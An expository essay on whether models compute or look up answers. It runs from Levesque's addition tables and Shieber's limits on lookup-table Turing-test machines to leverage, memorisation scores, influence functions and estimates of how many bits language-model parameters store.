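Book B is a pamphlet containing a 10 × 10 table with the sum of every pair of digits, and a few procedures for using it. To add 7 to 58, the person looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15, keeps the 5, then looks up the carried 1 with the 5 from 58 and finds 06, which gives 65. The person works down the right-hand column this way, carries what is left over into the next column, and continues to the left. Adding one digit takes three lookups because Levesque's procedure keeps a three-digit running total. A list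 has 200 digits, so 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries replace a book with 10²⁰⁰ entries.

Levesque claims that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. He thinks this holds even though the book contains a table, and he describes versions with smaller and larger tables to show why.

| Method | Digits handled at a time | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|
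| Binary addition | 1 binary digit | 4 |
| Book B | 1 | 100 |
| Book D | 2 | 10,000 |
| Book C | 10 | 10²⁰ |
| Book A | the whole list | 10²⁰⁰ |

Every method except Book A carries from one step to the next. Book C relies on a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. At about 37 bits per answer, the device would need to store about 460 exabytes (an exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes). Levesque considered this physically plausible, but at the very limit of what anyone could build in 2009. In his view, a person who uses Book C on lists of twenty numbers is adding, but in base ten billion instead of base ten.

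Now suppose that people only pass in two numbers. The same device answers every question in one step, and Levesque says that a person who had memorised all 10²⁰ answers still wouldn't know how to add. The stored table is the same in both cases, but its 10²⁰ entries are enough for 10²⁰⁰ lists with a rule for carrying and only 10²⁰ pairs without one. Levesque also thinks it matters how easily a method can be extended. Book B needs about one more page to handle lists of any length, while Book A would need every new answer written in.

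He therefore compares the amount stored with the number of inputs answered correctly. This comparison is a matter of degree, as the table shows. Only correct answers count, because a method such as the nearest-neighbour rule can return an answer for every input without being right.

### How long a conversation could a table cover?

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) uses a table of conversations for a different purpose. Suppose two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious. A table could list every possible history of such a conversation, with the other person's next reply. The table would be finite, though too large to fit in the observable universe. Computability theory concerns which functions a program can compute with no limit on time or memory, and a program can always compute a finite function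 by reading it from a table.

Aaronson uses this argument against the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. If a conversation has a maximum length, some program, such as a lookup table, can reproduce the human side of it, so an argument that machines can't pass the Turing test has to be about resources. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, since each extra bit doubles the number of possible histories. Column addition needs far fewer resources, since a list with twice as many digits takes about twice as much work.

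Penrose could have claimed that every program that passes the test must be about as wasteful as the table. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for that claim, and he thinks mathematicians have little hope of proving it even if it is true, because they can't yet prove much simpler statements about the minimum resources a computation needs. We already have a short method for addition, so the problem doesn't arise there. For other tasks, we would need to produce a short method to show that one exists.

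Aaronson also reports a common reply to Searle, which is that a giant table wouldn't understand its answers, but a compact program that gave the same answers might well, because it would need representations of concepts and some capacity to reason. He finds this reply extremely interesting because, if it is correct, whether a program is conscious could depend on how fast its resource needs grow. But he is reluctant to take a position on such a serious question.

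Shieber calculated how long a conversation a table could cover. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible conversations of n characters. A store of M bits can therefore cover conversations of at most about log₂M characters. If each of the smallest meaningful volumes of space in the universe held one bit, the total would be about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which Shieber rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. That limits the conversation to about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. With a store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger, the limit would still be about 800 words.

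In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he added the requirement that a stored answer reach the judge in time. Without this requirement, the limit is 36.6 seconds of speech, and a universe ten times older would raise it only to 37.2. But a signal from more than 36.6 light-seconds away would arrive too late, and the part of the store within that distance covers only 27.2 seconds. This lower limit shrinks the usable region again, and repeating the calculation soon gives a stable limit of 27.1 seconds, which does not depend on the size of the universe. A machine one mile in radius that stored a terabit in each cubic centimetre could cover 5.6 seconds.

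Shieber also answers Block's suggestion about infinitely divisible matter. According to work in quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. With that limit, the longest conversation drops to about 18 seconds.

These limits apply to a table that covers all possible conversations. A judge holds only a few, and a table with just those few would be small. Shieber answers this with a sampling argument. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, and the judge picks k of them at random. The probability that it succeeds in more than three quarters of the sample is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. A machine that passes can therefore almost certainly respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations,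 and if the conversations are long enough, no table could store that many.

The random choice is essential. Shieber describes a "cooked demo", in which the questioner stays within topics the programmers have prepared. An onlooker sees an impressive conversation but learns nothing about the program's general ability. Similarly, a fitted model's good answers are evidence against lookup only if the questions come from a range far too large to store and nobody has chosen them to match its training data.

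Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, and Block never needed it to be practical, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Block shows that a machine's behaviour can't logically guarantee how it works. Shieber's result is more useful for judging an actual model, because it shows that a short random test can rule out a lookup table for machines that obey physics.

### What the size argument leaves open

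Showing that a machine does not use a complete table is easier than showing what it does instead. McDermott (2014), in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, insists that the table in these arguments must be exhaustive and not rest on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". One machine Block suggests is of the kind McDermott excludes. It combines a modest tree of conversations with tricks like those of a 1960s program that could pass for a psychiatrist. We learn nothing about such a mixture by counting the entries of a complete table.

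Besides ruling out tables, Levesque argues that a person who can't look the sum up can only take the numbers apart, manipulate the pieces and put the results together, and that we would call any such procedure addition. But a short procedure can also be slightly wrong. A book could, for example, give instructions for working out each carry from only the three columns to the right. It would store no more sums than Book B and give the right answer for about 99.7% of random pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a test of a hundred random sums would probably not expose the error. Yet its answer to 1 + 99,999 would be 90,000. From the book's size we could correctly conclude that it isn't a table of answers, but not that it contains the ordinary method.

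The argument is also weak when there are few possible inputs. There are only 100 sums of two single digits, and Levesque notes that a person could find them with a table or by sliding one numbered ruler along another. Both methods give the same answers, and a description of either fits on a page. In the parable *Artificial Addition*, experts type a table of sums for numbers from zero to one hundred into pocket calculators, and philosophers argue that no machine can really add. Such a table has 10,201 entries, which is easy to store, so the calculator could pass every test within its range. A tester would have to ask about larger numbers to expose it.

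Computability theory doesn't distinguish lookup from computation, since reading a table counts as computing the function. The distinction is still meaningful, but drawing it requires considering memory, time or program length. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes a lookup table as a trade that uses more memory to minimise computation. Someone who knows one value by heart has made this trade for that value, but may still calculate all the others.

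The philosopher Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a different difficulty. Kripke imagines a person who had only ever added numbers below 57 and who now answers 125 to 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and otherwise it is 5, so the right answer here would be 5. Every sum the person had done before fits both functions, so their past answers can't show which one they were following.

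The five points raise the same difficulty, since they leave the value at x = 6 open. Finitely many answers never determine a function on an unlimited range. Counting entries doesn't help either. We could add one line to Book B so that the person writes 5 whenever a number has more than ten digits. The book would still fit in a pamphlet and be right about all 10²⁰⁰ lists in Levesque's room. We can prefer the version without the extra line because it is simpler, but that preference is our assumption and doesn't come from the answers.

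We can open a written book of instructions and find the line. This would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, because a person's mind contains no such list, and even a machine has finite parts that sometimes break. To say that the machine adds, we have to decide which of its outputs count as malfunctions. This is a practical reason to state the range of inputs when claiming that a model computes a function. Evidence can support the claim that a model adds numbers of up to ten digits, but the claim that it adds also covers numbers that nobody will ever test.

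### Networks made only of lookup tables

Levesque's Book B shows that a procedure can consist largely of table lookups, with the result of one becoming the input of the next. (Researchers have since found digit tables inside a language model too.) In 2018 Satrajit Chatterjee tested whether a machine could learn such an arrangement by memorising alone. His paper, *Learning and Memorization*, starts from the suspicion that neural networks might simply be memorising all their training data, even when they predict new examples well.

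His task was to separate images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from images of 5 to 9. Each image has 784 pixels, each either black or white. A single table with a row for every possible image would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, about 10²³⁶, which is more than Book A. The 60,000 training images would fill almost none of these rows, so the table's output for nearly every new image would be a guess.

Chatterjee built a network of small tables instead. Each table in the first layer takes eight randomly chosen pixels as input, so it needs only 2⁸ = 256 rows, one for each pattern. Training consists only of counting, without gradient descent or search. For each pattern, the training images with the label 0 and those with the label 1 are counted, and the table outputs the more common label. If the counts are equal or the pattern never occurred, the output is chosen at random and then fixed. Tables in later layers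 work the same way, but their inputs are the outputs of eight randomly chosen tables from the layer before. There are five layers of 1,024 tables, followed by one final table that gives the answer.

The network classified 89% of the training images correctly and 87% of 10,000 new ones, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy increased with depth. Tables in the first layer classified about 61% of the training images correctly on average, and tables in the fifth layer about 88%. With larger tables the method reached 90% on new images, compared with 97% for nearest neighbour and 98% for a standard neural network for images, and Chatterjee didn't claim that it was competitive.

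He describes this as generalisation from memorisation alone, which is accurate if memorising means filling in tables from examples. But the tables keep very little about any individual example. With 60,000 images and 256 rows, an average row combines the labels of more than 200 images, so it is closer to the totals used to fit a regression line than to a list of cases. The whole network has about 1.3 million rows but gives an answer for all 10²³⁶ possible images, so a network made entirely of lookup tables need not work as one big lookup table.

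Chatterjee also varied the number of inputs to each table, which moves the network gradually towards a list of individual cases.

| Inputs per table | Rows per table | Training images per row, on average | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 234 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 15 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

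There is a lot of variation around these averages because some patterns of pixels are far more common than others. Still, accuracy on new images drops sharply as the number of rows approaches the number of examples and many rows depend on a few images or on none. With twelve inputs, the network fits almost all of its training labels and also does best on new images. When Chatterjee shuffled the labels, a network of that size still fitted 82% of them, but its accuracy on new images was at chance. Tables of the same size can therefore hold either a usable pattern or many arbitrary labels, depending on the data, and we can't tell which by counting their rows.

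## Removing one example and fitting again

To measure how much a model depends on one example, we can remove the example, fit the model again and see how the prediction at that input changes. If we remove (1,2) from the five points, the least-squares line becomes y = 3.8 + 0.2x. It predicts 4.0 at x = 1, where the line fitted to all five points predicts 2.8. Including the point therefore moves the prediction 1.2 closer to its label, 2. By this test, the more that training on an example improves the model's prediction for it, the more the model has memorised that example.

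### Leverage

In linear regression we can work out the effect of removing a point without refitting the line, using only the point's residual and its leverage. The leverage, hᵢ = xᵢ′(X′X)⁻¹xᵢ, is the weight of the point's label in its own fitted value. For the five points the leverages are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. If the label at x = 1 were 3 instead of 2, the line's value there would rise by 0.6, from 2.8 to 3.4.

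Let m be the prediction at xᵢ from the line fitted without example i. Suppose we put the example back with m as its label. The line doesn't move, because it already passes through this point and no other line fits the remaining points better. Now we change the label from m to its real value, yᵢ. By the definition of leverage, the fitted value moves from m to m + hᵢ(yᵢ − m). The residual eᵢ is the label minus this fitted value, so eᵢ = (1 − hᵢ)(yᵢ − m), and

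yᵢ − m = eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

The left-hand side is the leave-one-out residual, the error on an example that the model hasn't seen. For (1,2) it is −0.8/0.4 = −2, which agrees with the refitted line's prediction of 4.0. (Someone who had both lines and all five inputs could also work out the deleted label.)

| Training example | Leverage | Prediction with it | Prediction without it | Increase in squared error without it |
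|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.36 |
| (2, 4) | 0.3 | 3.4 | 3.14 | 0.37 |
| (3, 5) | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.75 | 0.56 |
| (4, 4) | 0.3 | 4.6 | 4.86 | 0.37 |
| (5, 5) | 0.6 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 0.21 |

The five leverages add up to 2, the number of coefficients. Each leverage is a sum of products of feature values, each multiplied by the matching entry of (X′X)⁻¹. Adding over all the examples turns the products of feature values into the entries of X′X, so the total for the five points is 5 × 1.1 + 2 × 15 × (−0.3) + 55 × 0.1 = 2. In general, the total is the sum of the diagonal entries of X′X(X′X)⁻¹. This product is the identity matrix, which has a 1 on the diagonal for each coefficient.

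With two coefficients and a million points, the average leverage is two millionths, and a typical label has almost no effect on its own fitted value. But a single label can still completely determine its own fitted value. Suppose 999,999 of the points have x = 3 and one has x = 10. The fitted line passes through the mean label at x = 3 and exactly through the lone point, whose leverage is 1.

For the fourth-degree polynomial, which returns every training label, all five leverages are 1. The formula for the leave-one-out residual then gives 0/0, so we have to refit. Four points don't determine five coefficients, so the result depends on how we choose among the polynomials that fit them. If we use the cubic through the remaining four points, the prediction at x = 1 drops from 2 to −3.

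### The memorisation score

Feldman gives a version of the test for classifiers in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. An example's memorisation score is the probability that a model trained on the whole dataset predicts the example's label, minus the same probability for a model trained without that example. The probabilities are taken over the random choices in training, such as a network's starting parameters. Feldman treats a label as memorised if the score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. The score averages over possible training runs, so it describes a training method and a dataset, and may not hold for a particular trained model.

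A fitted line rarely predicts a label exactly, so regression needs a score based on error, like the one in the last column of the table. The points (1,2) and (5,5) have the same leverage, but their scores are 3.36 and 0.21. Leverage depends only on the inputs and measures how much a label could affect the line's prediction at that point. The score also depends on how well the other examples predict that label.

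Usynin and colleagues prefer to define memorisation by a score of this kind rather than by the generalisation gap. But Feldman shows that the average memorisation score over possible datasets equals the expected generalisation gap, so the score in effect divides the gap among the individual examples.

### The argument from rare cases

Feldman argues that accurate learning requires memorisation when the data contain many rare cases. Suppose that each class of images consists of many subpopulations, such as different species of birds, and that a model can't label a subpopulation reliably until it has seen a member. In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Memorising that one example will help with later members if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, but it is almost useless if the subpopulation is far rarer, because another member will hardly ever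 turn up. A learner can't tell from a single example which kind of subpopulation it came from, so it has to memorise the useless examples to gain from the useful ones.

Feldman analyses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 possible items and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are items that appear only once. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner, whose error is about 15% with ten equally common classes. A learner has to memorise isolated mislabelled examples for the same reason, provided that an observed label is more likely to be right than wrong. But if the data contain many other members of a mislabelled example's subpopulation, the learner can infer the correct label from them.

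The argument assumes that other examples don't predict the rare one's label. If the labels follow a straight line, a learner can predict a rare example's label from the common ones without memorising it. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far results showing that memorisation is necessary apply to typical datasets.

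For some tasks, a learner has to store more of an example than its label. The lecture slides *When is Memorization Necessary for Machine Learning?* (2025) describe a task in which the inputs are long strings of bits from many clusters, and the learner has to name the cluster that a new string came from. In each cluster, some bits are fixed and the rest are random. Many examples from one cluster would show which bits are fixed. With only one example, the learner can't tell, so it has to store nearly the whole string, including the random bits, to come close to the best possible accuracy.

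### Measuring the scores of images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs). Retraining without each of 50,000 examples in turn, with enough repeats to average out the randomness of training, would have taken millions of runs. They instead trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the other datasets, each network on a random 70% of the data. For every example, they compared the networks trained on it with the rest.

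On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them all reduced accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when the same number of images were removed at random. Feldman and Zhang also looked for test images that benefited from a memorised training image of the same class. They counted a pair if the training image had a score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 0.15. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 were paired with only one training image.

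They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% overall, and from 72.1% to 45.4% on the test images in the pairs. The fall on those test images accounted for nearly all of the overall drop. This is good evidence that memorising particular images helps with particular new ones, though some of the effect comes from how people collected the images. Where the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar pictures taken separately.

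Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then refitted only its last layer, a linear classifier, on random subsets. Only 38 images then had scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. They conclude that most of the memorisation happens in the earlier layers, which had already placed the memorised images close to others of their class. The shortcut removes an image from the last layer's training data but leaves its effects in the earlier layers, so a low score can mean that the experimenter didn't refit the part of the model that depends on the example.

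### When linear regression has to fit its noise

We can also ask whether the best linear regression has to fit its training labels closely. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, consider overparameterised models. They define memorisation by training error and ask how small it must be for the best predictions. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise and γ the number of coefficients per example. For independent features and small noise, the best method has a training error of about

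σ⁴/(σ² + 1 − 1/γ),

on a scale where the noiseless labels have a variance of 1. If there are two coefficients per example and σ² = 0.01, this is about 0.0002, fifty times smaller than the noise variance. A method with a substantially larger training error predicts worse, and its excess prediction error grows at least in proportion to its training error. Without much noise, each label is precise information about the coefficients, and a model that leaves it unfitted wastes some of that information.

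The best method is ridge regression with a small penalty, so the theorem doesn't require exact interpolation. In the same example, the interpolating solution with the smallest coefficients has a prediction error of about 0.5, only about 0.0004 higher than the best ridge regression. That ridge regression has an average leverage of about 0.98, so it depends on its individual labels almost as much as the interpolating polynomial does. The theorem doesn't apply to the straight line through five points, which has fewer coefficients than examples. Cheng and colleagues add that their bounds become uninformative for kernel regression and that the question remains open for classification.

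Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, show that whether memorisation helps or harms depends on the prior, the probability distribution over the coefficients before anyone sees the labels. V is the average variance of the noiseless labels under the prior, and J is their Fisher information, which is large when the prior has sharp peaks. If σ² is at most 1/J, any method with a training error above Jσ⁴ predicts worse than the best method. If σ² is at least V, the same is true of any method with a training error below σ² − V.

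For independent, normally distributed noiseless labels with variance 1, both V and 1/J equal 1. With a noise variance of 0.01, the training error must not exceed 0.0001, a hundredth of the noise variance. With a noise variance of 100, it must be at least 99, so the model should hardly fit the noise. If the prior makes most coefficients close to zero, 1/J is much smaller than V, and memorisation is necessary only when there is very little noise. There is no simple rule yet for noise variances between 1/J and V, and Cheng and Barber show that the best ratio of training error to noise can go up and down as the noise increases.

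### Rare features in new combinations

In a linear model, a memorised value can also help with inputs unlike any training example. Suppose many examples show that a common feature has a coefficient of 2. One training example combines it with a rare feature A and has label 5, and another combines it with a rare feature B and has label 6. Fitting both exactly gives A a coefficient of 3 and B a coefficient of 4. For a new input with A and B but not the common feature, the model predicts 7.

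The first of these examples has leverage 1. Without it, the interpolating solution with the smallest coefficients would give A a coefficient of zero and predict 2 instead of 5. By the removal test, the model has memorised the example. But the prediction of 7, like the polynomial's 17 at x = 6, comes from arithmetic and isn't a stored label. So a high memorisation score doesn't show that a model is only looking up answers.

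Zhou, Ma and Ge (2026) prove a general version in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*. If feature frequencies fall off fast enough, most examples contain at most one rare feature, and the model can fit that feature's coefficient from a single appearance. With label noise, the error on a new combination of t rare features is roughly σ²t.

They also trained neural networks to add the values of three images. Most were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets, each of which had a value from 0 to 9 and appeared in only one training example. The test inputs combined two of these ten characters. A network that processed the images separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18. With strong weight decay, its training loss rose only from 0.0004 to 0.0245, but its test loss rose to 2.87. A network that mixed the three images from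 its first layer also fitted the training data closely, but its test loss was about 23. Memorising therefore helped only when the network's structure allowed it to recombine what it had memorised. Strong weight decay may do other damage, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation. The test also used the same ten character images as the training.

### Influence functions and language models

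Nobody can retrain a large language model once for every document in its training data, so researchers use influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, to estimate the effect of removing a document. They calculate how the fitted parameters would respond to a very small increase in one example's weight in the training loss. The rate of change is −H⁻¹∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the example's loss and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the total loss curves. They assume that removing the example altogether would have a proportional effect in the opposite direction.

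For the line, this approximation estimates that removing example i changes the prediction at xᵢ by hᵢeᵢ in size, but the true change is hᵢeᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). For (1,2), the estimate is 0.48 and the true change is 1.2. For a point with a leverage of two millionths, the two are almost equal. The approximation is therefore worst for examples with high leverage, whose labels the model depends on most.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied influence functions to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical tasks were two-step arithmetic, finding the slope between two points, and solving linear equations.

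For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions too, even though the numbers differed, while most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Documents with a formula or code for calculating a slope were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying procedures learned from many documents rather than by retrieving answers.

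This fits computation better than lookup, but the evidence is indirect. The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the most influential documents for reasoning might be rare ones outside it. They searched part of the sample for answers that the ranking had missed. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found steps of the answer in documents outside the top 500, so those documents were available but not very influential. For slopes and linear equations, they found only three such steps, so the absence of answers from the top of those rankings is weaker evidence. The influence estimates also leave out the attention layers and the later fine-tuning. In the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts, the reverse of what we might expect if the model computed its reasoning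 answers and looked up facts.

Format may explain some of the correlations. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote five sets of questions in seven answer formats and compared the gradients. Gradients from different tasks with the same kind of answer format had an average alignment of about 0.4, where 1 would mean identical directions, while those from the same task in different kinds of format had an alignment of about zero. Kim, Jung and colleagues studied fine-tuning examples and plain gradient similarity, so their result doesn't directly refute Ruis and colleagues, who also used the Hessian. Ruis and colleagues mostly found no correlation among control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, though they accept that formatting explains some of the correlation.

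Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, checked influence scores against retraining. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and estimated the effect of each block of text by following it through every training step. Over a whole training run, the rank correlation between predicted and observed effects was only about 0.2, close to chance. Over stretches of 100 steps, in the larger of their two models, it was between 0.86 and 0.99. But the rankings of individual blocks didn't carry over to runs with a different random seed, where the correlation was at most 0.09, so which blocks mattered depended on chance details of the training run. Ruis and colleagues used a different method on much larger models, but these results are a reason to trust their findings about kinds of document more than the rank of any single document.

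### Duplicated examples

The removal test fails when the data contain copies. Suppose our data contain the point (1,2) 100 times and the other four points once each. The line then predicts about 2.0132 at x = 1, very close to the label. If we remove one copy, the prediction becomes 2.0134. Each copy has a leverage of about 0.01 and a memorisation score near zero, but removing all 100 copies would return the prediction to 4.0. For the interpolating polynomial, the test fails with only two copies. Removing one does not change the polynomial, so the score is zero even though the polynomial still returns the label.

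A language model can likewise store a passage word for word yet have a score near zero for each copy, because it can learn the passage from the remaining copies. The copies don't have to be identical. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a test of influence methods in which researchers fine-tune a model on invented facts and vary how many differently worded documents state each fact.

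One remedy is to remove all the copies together, but removing a large group can also take away what the model needs to learn a procedure. Lee and colleagues tested their models on problems that required adding and then multiplying. This order never occurred in training, so the models couldn't have recalled the answers from the worked examples they were trained on. When they continued training a partly trained model without any worked examples, it solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. The model may have needed the worked examples to learn the method, or just to learn the answer format, which was the same as in the test.

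## What the parameters store and what can be recovered from them

The removal test fails when the training data contains duplicates. Duplicates cause less trouble if we instead measure how many bits of information about the training data a single fitted model's parameters hold. Picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂N bits, so answering a yes-or-no question takes one bit and choosing among 1,024 possibilities takes ten.

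### The information in a fitted line

When we fit a linear model to n points with noisy labels, the noise leaves each coefficient with an uncertainty proportional to 1/√n. Digits finer than this uncertainty reflect only noise, so we can round them off. The number of values worth telling apart is then proportional to √n, so specifying one takes about ½log₂n bits, give or take a constant that depends on the noise and the range of values the coefficient could have. Ignoring that constant, k coefficients take (k/2)log₂n bits, which is about 10 bits for two coefficients and 1,000 points.

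The labels take far more bits to store than the line's coefficients. Suppose the labels are lengths in whole millimetres, and the residuals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 mm. Each residual then takes about 5.4 bits, and all 1,000 take about 5,400, none of which are stored in the line. Minimum description length, a principle for choosing between models, adds the bits for the coefficients to the bits for the residuals and selects the model with the smallest total. A third coefficient takes about 5 bits, so it is worth adding if it reduces the bits for the residuals by more than that. A polynomial through all 1,000 points has no residuals, but its coefficients determine every label, so they take at least as many bits as the labels.

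Different labels can give the same line. Fitting the five points with the line's own predictions as labels (2.8, 3.4, 4.0, 4.6 and 5.2) gives that line again, so somebody who has only the line can't tell whether the points lay exactly on it or missed it by as much as 1.0.

How much a person can learn from the line also depends on what else they know. Suppose they know the five inputs and know that every label is a whole number from 1 to 5. Only five of the 3,125 possible lists of labels give this line: (2,4,5,4,5), (1,5,5,5,4), (2,5,3,5,5), (3,3,4,5,5) and (4,1,5,5,5). The line therefore supplies about 9.3 of the 11.6 bits needed to identify the labels. The share is this large because the dataset is tiny. With 1,000 points, inputs from 1 to 1,000 and the same kind of labels, identifying all the labels takes about 2,322 bits. The exact coefficients supply at most 33 of them, because they depend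 on the labels only through Σy, which has 4,001 possible values, and Σxy, which has about two million.

A parameter can't store more than its precision allows. If we round the coefficients of the fourth-degree polynomial to two decimal places, its value at x = 5 changes from 5, the training label, to 6. Neural network parameters usually have 16 or 32 bits each, which sets an upper limit on storage, but we can infer little from that limit about how much of the space training uses.

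### Separating memorisation from generalisation

Morris and colleagues, in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure storage by compression. If a language model assigns a text probability p, arithmetic coding can compress the text to about −log₂p bits, and anyone with the same model can decode it. A model that has stored a text assigns it a high probability, so the code is short. But the code is also short when the model can predict the text without having stored it, as a model that can add predicts a correct sum.

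They separate the two cases with a second model, the reference, which represents the general pattern in the data. Suppose a text takes 100 bits to encode with the reference alone, and 60 bits with either the reference or the trained model, whichever compresses it better. They call the 40-bit difference unintended memorisation. Generalisation is the rest of the information that the trained model holds about the text.

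To apply this to linear regression, we take the true line as the reference. On average, the least-squares line's sum of squared errors on the training labels is lower than the true line's by the noise variance times the number of coefficients. That shortens the code for the whole dataset by about 0.72 bits per coefficient, or 1.4 bits for a line, regardless of the number of points. So only one or two bits of the information in a fitted line are unintended memorisation, in total across all the labels, and the rest is about the true line.

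To measure how much a language model can store, Morris and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048. This gives 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. Random strings have no pattern to generalise from, so a model can help encode them in fewer bits only by memorising them. The transformers had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters and were trained on sets of different sizes. They memorised small sets completely. With larger sets, the total number of bits memorised levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorised about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings.

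The slope was about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average across model sizes was 3.51 bits with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision increased storage by only 9%. If the figure of 3.6 bits holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. Its capacity would be about 0.002 bits per training token, far too little to keep most of that text word for word.

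### How far the figure can be trusted

Other estimates are lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels and another family of transformers, in which the fitted slope was only about 0.78. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2, which other researchers obtained by a different method. The 3.6 and 0.78 figures are both lower bounds, because gradient descent may fail to find the parameters that would store the most. Morris and colleagues also expected that the models trained on their two largest datasets would have memorised more with longer training.

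A more basic difficulty is that the split into memorisation and generalisation depends on the reference model. For real text, the reference was a large model trained on a much bigger collection that included the smaller model's training texts. If both models had stored a famous speech word for word, both would compress it to the same short length, so the method would measure zero unintended memorisation and count recitation as generalisation. Training the reference without the speech would avoid this, but that requires finding every occurrence of the speech in the data.

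We can also infer little about any particular text from an average per parameter. English carries about one bit per character, so a novel of 400,000 characters takes about 400,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is the capacity of about 110,000 parameters. A model with billions of parameters therefore has room for thousands of whole books, even if it can't store most of its training data.

In *Memory 1*, Ziming Liu (2026) repeated the random-data experiment on the simplest network he could find, a single linear layer. The layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a matrix to get a score for each of 40 labels, then picks the label with the highest score. The inputs and labels were random. As Liu added training examples, the number of labels the layer got right levelled off at roughly 40, 80, 120 and 160 for n equal to 10, 20, 30 and 40, which is about one label for every ten weights. A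 random choice among 40 labels carries 5.3 bits, so the layer stored about 0.53 bits per weight.

This is well below the 2 bits per parameter that single-layer networks can store, according to older results cited by Morris and colleagues. Liu used the same learning rate (the step size of training) for all four sizes and found that the results near the limit depended on it, so his numbers partly reflect the training method. He also counted correct answers rather than code length, so a close comparison with 3.6 is risky. Training by gradient descent stores far less per parameter than is possible in principle. In exact arithmetic, a single parameter could hold a whole dataset, as in Yang and Yang's network, which packs a block of examples into two integers.

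Liu also found that the random labels the layer got right weren't the ones for which it happened to have a low error before training. He thinks the layer finds accidental regularities in the sample, just as someone who saw 52 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin would do best on those tosses by always guessing heads. Such a layer applies one rule to many examples, which looks like computation, but the rule holds only for that sample. By Morris and colleagues' definition, this is unintended memorisation, because a reference model that gives heads and tails equal probability can't use the rule.

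### A generator that stops resembling its data

Storage can also show up in the outputs of a generative model. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, study a case simple enough to solve. Each training sample is a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. The model estimates the covariance matrix, a table of how the numbers vary together, and draws new samples from a normal distribution with that covariance. They measure memorisation by the overlap between a generated sample and the training sample it most resembles. An overlap of 1 means the two are the same up to scale, and 0 means they are unrelated.

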